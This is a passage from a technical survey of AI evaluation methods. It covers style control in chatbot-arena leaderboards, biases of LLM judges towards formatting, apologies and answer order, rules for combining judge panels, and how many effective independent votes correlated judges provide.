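The 2025 version lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which both had a lively style, and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7. Llama 4 Maverick had already caused a dispute, in which Arena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

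Without adjustment, very positive answers won 64% of their contests with neutral ones. Some of that advantage may come from model quality rather than tone, because newer models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones and may also have been better. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them.

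### How Arena ranks models now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has used the plain Bradley–Terry model by default since August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

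In May 2026, Arena added terms for two voter preferences unrelated to formatting. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. LLM judges similarly favour models from their own family, but the voters' preference may have a different cause. A model may simply continue more smoothly from earlier replies by a model from the same company.

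Since July 2026, visitors can also choose a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well, and that the danger is a polished answer that hides errors. It therefore checks for errors directly, using a system of search agents to estimate how likely each factual claim in a sample of answers is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins on factuality. The regression then fits one set of scores to both the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a default weight of 25%.

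The agents have labelled more than two million claims. Models' vote scores and fact-checking scores had only a weak positive correlation, so a ranking by votes gives little information about accuracy. When factuality counted for more, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, and Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. An answer that makes no checkable claims loses nothing on factuality, so the ranking relies on votes to penalise models that avoid saying anything useful.

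### Loading time as a style feature

Deciding which features count as style can be difficult. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a ranking based on votes that users cast during their own conversations. Its regression controls for length, markdown and the time an answer took to load, and includes a term for whether the user was already talking to the model.

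Users preferred longer answers. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Users also tended to prefer the answer that had taken longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But a model that reasons before answering is slower, and the reasoning may improve the answer. If it does, controlling for loading time removes some of the credit for that improvement from the model's score. With this control alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length fell from second place to seventh. It may have lost little credit for better answers, because Scale AI found that extra reasoning helped mainly on difficult questions, which its users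 rarely asked.

The markdown control is better justified for OpenAI's o3, which often returned answers without markdown when Scale AI called it through its API. Users saw plain text, which probably lost o3 some votes. Controlling for markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but with all the controls applied together it was ninth again.

### 137,113 French votes

The most detailed study of style control is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. The study measured only the text that users could see when they voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

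They started with five kinds of formatting, then added length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each formatting feature.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
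| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. On those votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% with formatting features alone, so the drop to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

To turn 19% into rating points, take the natural logarithm of 1.19, which is 0.174, and multiply it by 400 / ln(10):

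0.174 × 173.7 ≈ 30 points.

The same calculation gives 18 points for the 11% figure. Between two otherwise equal models, 30 points would raise a 50% win rate to 54%. If a model beats a rival 60% of the time and its answers contain one standard deviation more bold text, the adjustment reduces its lead from 70 points to 40, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%.

These effects are modest, but models on a leaderboard often have similar scores. On Scale AI's leaderboard, for example, five models were within 16 points of one another.

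Vocabulary variety had a stronger association than bold text in the full regression. Zilinskas and colleagues counted the distinct words in every stretch of 50 words, divided by 50, and averaged the results. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds, or 27 points. Unlike most of the other features, this measure was almost unrelated to length. It may reflect an answer's topic or precision as well as its style, since technical terms also increase variety.

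Some of the voters' apparent preference for certain styles came from other differences between models. When the regression ignored which model had written each answer, bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, and vocabulary variety with 32.3% higher odds. Models that use more bold text and more varied words also win for other reasons, which the regression accounts for when it includes model scores.

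The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Among those that moved furthest were:

| Model | Places moved, formatting only | Places moved, full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −19 | −48 |
| Mistral Small (2603) | −24 | −35 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | −21 | −33 |
| o4-mini | +13 | +28 |
| GPT-5.3 | +18 | +43 |

The overall order was more stable than these examples suggest, with a correlation of 0.93 between the original and fully adjusted ratings.

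Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users had sent only one message, but 3.1% when they had sent several. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. People may rely on visible structure until they have seen how well a model follows instructions, or those who choose to continue may have different questions or read differently from the start.

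The association between code blocks and winning also varied by type of task. There was almost none overall, but code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. An adjustment based on the overall figure would correct neither properly. Zilinskas and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they sorted the tasks with a simple, unvalidated keyword list.

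### Why the adjusted ranking may be less accurate

Adjusting a ranking for style removes only bias if style differences affect votes but are unrelated to quality. An invented example shows what happens when they are related.

Suppose voters don't care about bold text but do like complete answers, which adds 0.5 log-odds. Most models use one standard deviation more bold in their complete answers than in their short ones. The regression can't measure completeness, so it gives bold text a coefficient of about 0.5. Now compare two models that always write equally complete answers, one with bold text and one without:

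| | Log-odds for the model with bold text | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in quality | 0 | 50% |
| Original ranking | 0 | 50% |
| Adjusted ranking | −0.5 | 38% |

The original ranking was right, and the adjustment introduced an error. In real data, voters probably respond partly to the bold text and partly to the quality that goes with it. The votes alone can't show how large each effect is.

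Some of the formatting may be useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and other visual cues helped people learn from teaching materials. In their own data, models that formatted more had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting sways voters, or because better models also lay out their answers better.

Overlap between features causes a different problem. The regression has to split the association shared by length, bold text and lists among them, and the split changes whenever a feature is added or removed. In the French study, a higher proportion of distinct words in the whole answer was associated with 26.3% lower odds, even though more variety within 50-word stretches was associated with higher odds. The proportion falls automatically as an answer gets longer, so its coefficient mixes vocabulary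 with length. An analyst can use such a regression to estimate how far the ranking depends on presentation as a whole, but not how much of a model's success came from its lists.

As with length control, the effects of any unmeasured style remain in the model scores. Even measuring a feature can miss how well it is used, since a count of bold phrases is the same whether they highlight the main points or random words.

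If style control removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks. These are the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Original | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
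| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation in all seven cases, and the full adjustment lowered it in six. With so few models, these differences could be due to chance. The seven results also aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several benchmarks. Still, nothing here suggests that style control brought the ranking closer to measured ability.

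However, adjusting for formatting raised the correlation with all four Arena vote rankings that the study tried, by 0.01 to 0.07. These differences could also be due to chance.

Individual results can make the adjustment look better than this. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, closer to what many people would expect. Neither model had a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the largest corrections were not tested against it. Style control moved two models that did have entries further from their order on the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above Gemini 2.5 Flash there, but it ranked ten places below Flash without style control and 15 places below with it.

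Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the rankings with and without the adjustment and stating what the adjustment removes. If a model holds its place in both, its position doesn't depend much on the measured features. If it moves 40 places, a reader should be cautious about either position. They also recommend that arenas randomly add or remove formatting without changing the content. Votes on those answers would measure the effect of the formatting itself, as the paired tests of judges do.

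### Preferences that people share with judges

Researchers criticise LLM judges for favouring length, bold text and a positive tone, but all three are also associated with winning human votes. If a benchmark compares its results with an unadjusted arena ranking, the judge's high correlation with that ranking may even depend on its preference for formatting. For a benchmark meant to predict what users choose, the judge's preferences are a bias only where they differ from users' preferences.

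LLM judges probably weigh some style features differently from human voters. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred answers with emojis when Zhang and colleagues tested it, while Arena's coefficient for emojis is close to zero. However, the first result is a preference between two versions of the same answer, while the second is an association across answers that differ in many ways.

A benchmark owner could make a fairer comparison by fitting the same regression to human votes and to the judge's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. For example, the coefficient for bold text might be 0.40 for the judge and 0.17 for the voters. If the benchmark is meant to predict users' choices, the owner should remove only the difference, 0.23 per standard deviation, because removing the full 0.40 would also remove a preference that users have.

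This comparison also reduces the problem with completeness. If bold answers are often more complete, both coefficients will be too high, but subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error. It cancels fully only if the judge and the voters give completeness equal weight. A judge that detects missing steps more often than voters do would get a higher coefficient for bold text, and the owner would mistake its better judgement for bias.

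## Choosing and combining a panel of judges

The adjustments described so far correct the results of a single judge. A benchmark's owner can instead use a judge panel, in which several LLM judges assess the same answers and their verdicts are combined. A panel evens out some random errors and weakens a bias when its members lean in different directions, but it does little about a preference they all share.

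### Three small judges against one large one

In 2024, most evaluations used GPT-4 as the only judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested whether a panel of three smaller models could do better for less money. Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each judged every answer independently.

The tests covered five sets of question-answering tasks and Arena-Hard. For question answering, each judge saw a reference answer and marked the model's answer correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict counted. On Arena-Hard, the judges used a five-point scale. Three judges often gave three different scores, so the researchers averaged them.

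The first three numeric columns show agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
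| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. That is an eighth of the price for input and about a seventh for output.

Much of the improvement over GPT-4 came from the choice of judges, not from combining them. Haiku alone beat GPT-4 in every column and beat the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its results. Its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the prompt included an instruction not to overthink, perhaps because it had been checking answers against its own knowledge instead of the reference. Combining the judges added consistency, since the panel came first or second everywhere.

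The panel also treated the evaluated models more evenly. On HotpotQA questions that required several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge reported for a model with the accuracy according to people. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most uneven judge. On another set, each model that also served as a judge received higher marks from itself than from any other judge, but in a panel of three, such a judge has only a third of the influence on the result.

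We can learn little about formatting or tone from these results because the annotators checked only whether an answer contained the reference answer. The study used this criterion partly to keep the annotators' own taste in style from affecting their judgments. The study also did not determine how to select a panel's members.

### Opposing and shared preferences

Suppose judge i scores an answer as

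score(i) = quality + b(i) + e(i),

where b(i) is the judge's bias towards the answer's style and e(i) is random error. The mean score of k judges is then

quality + average of the b(i) + average of the e(i).

If the random errors of k judges are independent, the typical size of their average falls with the square root of k, so four judges have half the random error of one. Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the error falls more slowly in practice. Adding judges reduces the average bias only if some of them lean the other way, so a large panel with a shared preference will give a precise but biased estimate.

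The five judges in *Judging the Judges* show how this works. When they compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, their average bias score was

(0.76 + 0.72 + 0.68 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 5 = +0.53.

The panel's bias is smaller than that of the worst judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but five times as large as that of the best, GPT-4o.

The scores for padded answers ranged from −0.12 for Claude to +0.44 for Llama and averaged +0.18. A panel of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have averaged +0.03, close to no preference. But the same three judges averaged +0.50 on markdown, so a panel with almost no average bias on one feature can still be biased on another.

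How far the judges' preferences cancel out also depends on the topic. On creative writing, GPT-4o's preference for prose offset the other four judges' mild preference for markdown, and the average across the five was +0.06. On factual questions, all five preferred markdown, and the average was +0.76. On coding, GPT-4o preferred prose by only 0.15, and the average was +0.57.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of averaging on a different kind of task, rating the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Groups of three different models had 37% less bias than single judges on sentiment and 35% less on toxicity. Adding a second judge helped, but adding more than three made little further difference.

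### Mean, median, majority or unanimity

The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the membership. Take the five markdown scores again and suppose, for simplicity, that the judges decide independently and never declare a tie. A bias score of +0.76 then means choosing markdown 88% of the time. Three rules give these results for answers with the same content:

| Rule | Markdown wins | Prose wins | Tie | Bias score |
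|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (each answer gets its share of the votes) | 76.6% | 23.4% | – | +0.53 |
| Majority | 92.4% | 7.6% | – | +0.85 |
| Unanimous, otherwise a tie | 24.5% | under 0.1% | 75.5% | +0.24 |

Majority voting makes the panel more biased than any of its members. Averaging counts a 3–2 vote as a narrow win, but majority voting counts it as a full win, and when the judges share a preference, most narrow wins go in that direction. This result depends on the assumption that the judges are independent. If they were all swayed on the same pairs, the majority would have a bias score of +0.68, the same as the middle judge.

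Unanimity has the lowest bias score only because it leaves three quarters of the pairs undecided. Among the pairs it does decide, markdown wins nearly every one.

With two possible verdicts, the median is the same as the majority. With numerical scores, the median limits the effect of one extreme judge. If formatting raises three judges' scores by 3, 0 and 0 points, the mean rises by 1 and the median doesn't move. But if the changes are +1, +1 and −1, the mean rises by 0.33 and the median by 1, because the median ignores the drop that partly offsets the two increases in the mean.

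*CARE* (Zhao, Shin et al., 2026) measured how much style moves a panel's scores under different rules for combining them. Panels of 11 to 20 small open-weight judges scored answers from 1 to 10 before and after GPT-4 added either emojis and formatting or a fake citation. Formatting changed the majority score by 0.92 points on average and the mean by 0.51. Fake citations changed them by 0.82 and 0.33.

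On 12 datasets with human labels, though, the mean was more accurate than the majority vote on eight and less accurate on four, so a benchmark owner has to compare the rules on the benchmark's own data.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a method meant to separate quality from shared bias without human labels. It estimates hidden factors that move several judges' scores together, treats the strongest as quality and the others as bias, and weights the judges accordingly. In a set of peer reviews, one of the bias factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. The method reduced the effect of formatting to 0.38 points, and one of its two versions was the most accurate rule on 11 of the 12 datasets.

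The method's weak point is its assumption that judges agree about quality more than about anything else. If they all like markdown but disagree about content, the strongest shared factor could be their preference for markdown. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to guard against this.

Simpler weights improve accuracy less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), giving more accurate judges more weight raised a panel's accuracy on one task from 72.0% to 72.2%.

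Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense when wrongly accepting an answer does much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had every possible committee of one to six open models review 492 database queries written by other models or by the committee's own members. A committee accepted a query only if every member called it correct. The researchers then ran each query on ten databases to check whether it was correct.

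Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five that had to agree unanimously accepted few wrong queries, but they also rejected more correct ones, because each added judge could veto a query. Committees of the same size differed considerably depending on their members. Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity partly because a majority can amplify a bias that its members share. That makes sense for a company that sends rejected queries to a human reviewer, but a benchmark that has to rank models can't use a rule that leaves most close comparisons undecided.

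### An apology in front of an unsafe answer

The most direct test of whether panels reduce this kind of bias concerns safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators had marked the safer answer in each pair. Eleven judges from five model families also judged which answer was safer, with ties allowed.

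The researchers then changed the answers in ways that should not affect safety. They put an apology at the start, added a fake source, ended with an offer of further help, or had Command R rephrase the answer at greater length. One altered answer apologises, says the chatbot cannot respond, and then supplies the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The researchers also swapped the order of the answers.

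The researchers measured the effect in two ways. In the near-identical test, each judge compared an answer with an altered version of the same answer, and the result is the bias score from the earlier paired tests multiplied by 100. In the win-rate test, the judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers altered all of one model's answers to see how much its win rate changed. For order, a positive number means the judge preferred the answer that came first.

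| Judge | Apology, near-identical answers | Apology, change in win rate | Order, change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 |
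| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology (an effect of up to 98%, according to the paper's text). The apology moved its win rates by only 15 points, probably because other differences between two models' answers usually outweigh it, but a 15-point shift would still be enough to reorder most leaderboards.

GPT-4o showed no preference for either position when judging near-identical answers, presumably because it recognised them as equal, but the order of the answers moved the win rates from its judgments by 15 points. Longer wording and offers of help moved win rates by no more than about 2 points. No judge clearly favoured answers with a fake source, and several marked them down.

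Agreement with the annotators did not show which judges were robust. Llama 3 70B agreed with them most often, in 71% of cases, but strongly favored apologies. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, but its verdicts barely changed with any of the added text. This may be because real refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge that favors apologies will often pick the safer answer.

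Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then formed three juries, each deciding by majority vote. One had the larger models from each family and another had the smaller ones. For the third, they chose Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people and their opposite preferences on order.

The balanced jury was the most robust of the three in both tests and clearly better than a typical single judge. It agreed with the annotators in 70% of cases, about as often as the best single judges, but it still reacted to apologies and to order. Based on the table, it may have reacted to apologies because two of its three members favoured them and could outvote Command R Plus under majority voting. Including Command R, which disliked apologies, might have offset this preference, but it agreed with the annotators as rarely as Command R Plus did.

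The researchers chose the jury using the same tests they then used to evaluate it, so it may do less well on new answers. Swapping the order of the answers is a cheaper way to address order bias, so a panel's few places are better used to address other biases.

The study didn't include human comparisons of answers with and without the added apology. It assumes the apology shouldn't affect the judgment, which is reasonable when the unsafe text follows anyway.

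### A jury stricter than the physicians

Judges that agree can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used a jury to score diagnoses for patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists first agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 cases. Ten language models then diagnosed the same cases, and the researchers collected the diagnoses the hospital's doctors had recorded on the wards.

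Scoring all the diagnoses on four qualities took more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for the specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 therefore scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the specialists' reference, with its source hidden. The researchers used the mean of the three scores because the judges agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage.

The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.92 or higher. All three put GPT-5.1 first and the ward diagnoses last. The judges were also among the ten models being ranked, but none showed a systematic preference for its own diagnoses. One of the judges, Claude Opus 4.1, came last among the models.

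The jury was nevertheless about one point stricter than the specialists when both scored the same diagnoses. Finding this gap took 300 expert scores of model diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses, because the judges' agreement with one another could not have revealed it.

Bassett and colleagues used these scores to calibrate each judge separately on each quality with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an estimate of what the specialists would have given. For example, if diagnoses that a judge scores at 2 receive about 3.1 from specialists, every 2 becomes 3.1. The replacements never reverse the order of two scores from the same judge. Separate calibration also evened out the differences between o3, the most lenient judge, and Opus, the strictest.

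After calibration, GPT-5.1's overall score rose from 3.35 to 4.01, and the score for the ward diagnoses rose from 2.50 to 3.57. The order of the models stayed essentially the same, but the difference between the best and worst results shrank from 29% to 13% because high scores had less room to rise before reaching the top of the scale. Benchmark owners need this correction more if they report whether models meet a fixed standard than if they only rank the models.

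This kind of calibration doesn't remove style bias, because it adjusts each score based only on the score itself. If a judge gives a neatly formatted answer a 4 and the same answer in plain text a 3, calibration changes both scores but never puts the formatted answer below the plain one. Correcting for formatting would require including it as an input.

The jury's scores correlated more strongly with the specialists' scores than those of a second panel of physicians did. For the main diagnosis, the correlation was 0.68 for the jury and 0.40 for the physicians, who had rescored only 30 diagnoses. As with the judge in EuroExec, part of the jury's advantage may come from consistency, which averaging three scores improves.

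The specialists could be wrong too. More senior physicians reviewed 20 cases in which the specialists and the models disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when measured against the senior physicians' diagnoses. These cases were not a random sample, but they show that a jury can faithfully apply a reference that is wrong.

### Selecting the members

A benchmark owner can start by excluding judges from the model families being ranked, since Awuni and colleagues found a family preference in all four families they tested. If the benchmark covers every major developer, there may be no unrelated judges left. The owner can still exclude judges from individual comparisons, so that neither the Qwen judge nor the Llama judge votes when a Qwen model is compared with a Llama model. The panel then changes between comparisons, which is manageable for pairwise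 verdicts but distorts numerical scores unless the owner first corrects for how strict each judge is.

If related judges have to stay on the panel, the owner can publish the ranking with and without their votes. Ullah and Serwadda did this for their committees and found that self-review worked well for the strongest models but was useless for at least one weaker model.

Next, the owner tests each remaining judge for bias on the benchmark's own kinds of tasks. Checking a judge's agreement with people is not enough, as Llama 3 70B's bias towards apologies shows. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from an analysis in which one of four judges lacked the others' preference for long answers. Stronger judges need testing too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), bias towards padded answers was 0.55 for the weakest judge and about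 0.13 for one of the strongest, but that strong judge still changed 15% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

The benchmark's owner should keep the sign of each result and split the results by topic. The owner can then average the results for every possible panel and choose one whose judges are all accurate enough and whose averages are close to the benchmark's standard on every feature that matters.

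The five judges in *Judging the Judges* form ten possible panels of three. The one with the least preference for markdown consists of Claude, Llama and GPT-4o:

| Panel | Markdown | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Llama, GPT-4o | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama | +0.63 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o alone | +0.10 | −0.04 |

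An owner who picks judges without testing them could end up with the bottom panel. But even the best panel is far more biased than GPT-4o alone, so an owner who cares mainly about markdown would do better to use only GPT-4o or give it more weight. On factual questions, though, GPT-4o's own score rises to +0.40.

Choosing judges from different developers does not replace these measurements. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each consisted of judges from two different families.

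Some owners may want to choose judges separately for each answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trained a program to predict which judges would be reliable for each answer. On sources of summaries outside its training data, its agreement with human ratings was higher than a fixed jury's on one source (0.70 against 0.64) and lower on another (0.63 against 0.68). A fixed panel is also easier to explain to the developers whose models it ranks.

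The benchmark's owner needs to measure the chosen panel's bias again on new pairs of answers, using the benchmark's voting rule, because picking the best of many panels favours those whose measured bias was low by chance in the first test. If every available judge prefers markdown, no choice of members or weights will remove that bias from the panel. The owner then has to strip the formatting before judging or adjust for it in the ranking.

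## Measuring how many independent votes a panel provides

How much more reliable a panel of nine judges is than a panel of three depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this overlap and converted it into a number of effective votes, which is usually about two for panels of nine to 32 judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for large panels goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter independently picks the correct one of two options with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

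| Number of voters | Majority is right if p = 70% | Majority is right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Judges' errors are independent if knowing that one judge got a question wrong doesn't change the probability that another did too. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a panel of nine copies of it would also be right 70% of the time.

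The theorem can fail even when judges are not copies of one another. Suppose every judge gets the easy half of the questions right, but the other half are misleading, and each judge independently has only a 40% chance of getting each one right. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine judges gets all the easy questions right but only 27% of the others, for an average of 63%, which is worse than any single judge. Attractive formatting on a wrong answer could mislead judges in this way.

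### The effective-votes formula

To measure the overlap between two judges, mark each item 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if the judge got it right, then correlate the two records. If e(i) is judge i's error rate, the correlation is

φ(i, j) = [P(both wrong) − e(i) · e(j)] / √[e(i)(1 − e(i)) · e(j)(1 − e(j))].

The panel's φ is the average of φ over all pairs of judges. It is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if all judges get the same items wrong. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, both will be wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent and on about 17% when φ = 0.391.

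The number of effective votes from k judges is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same area may give similar answers. If each vote has variance v, the average of k correlated votes has variance v · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k, and the average of n independent votes has variance v / n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

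For nine judges with φ = 0.391,

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

Five such judges provide 1.95 independent votes, and a hundred provide 2.52. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1 / φ, so judges with this correlation can't provide more than about 2.6 votes, however many there are. The count measures how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate the votes are.

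### Nine judges and 100 annotators

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a May 2026 study by Guneet Kohli of Apple. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

The judges worked on three datasets for language inference, which tests what follows from a short text. In MNLI and SNLI, they classified whether one statement implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli sampled 1,000 items per dataset, split equally among low, medium and high annotator disagreement, and added 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

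Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating votes that kept each judge's own pattern of errors but removed the correlation between judges.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

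On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Agreement was also a weaker sign of accuracy than it would be if errors were independent, since 9.1% of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong instead of about 0.02%.

Some of these shared errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the annotators chose the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

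The simulation treated items with more human disagreement as harder, but this adjustment for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. An item can also be hard for language models but not for people, and the simulation would count the resulting errors as a failure of independence. The panel loses accuracy in either case, but the distinction matters for explaining the gap.

Kohli tried several ways to close the gap. Weighting judges by accuracy barely helped. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes without human labels, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

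Changing the panel or its instructions didn't help much either. Rewording the prompt left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced it to 1.93, probably because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. Removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate.

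Human annotators' votes overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, though this range comes from simulated panels that treat the annotators as interchangeable.

Judges that score chatbot answers also tend to fail together. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) used 13 open-weight judges on three collections of rated answers and reported correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judge failures. With correlations that high, the formula limits a panel to about two independent votes, however many judges it has.

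### How many people a panel is worth

Counting each verdict as right or wrong discards information. Suppose 60% of annotators say that one statement implies another, 10% say that it contradicts it, and 30% say that it does neither. A judge that answers "neither" agrees with three times as many people as one that answers "contradicts", but both count as wrong.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore compared judges with the full distribution of human labels. They gave 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets to 32 newer models from ten developers and calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the panel. That number depended on which property of the panel they had to match.

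| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| People needed to match the panel's closeness to the human split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| People needed to match the variety of the judges' deviations from that split | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The 60/30/10 example shows how the closeness measure works. If h is the share of people choosing each label, the labels of m random people will differ from the true split by an expected squared error of

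(1 − sum of h²) / m = (1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01) / m = 0.54 / m.

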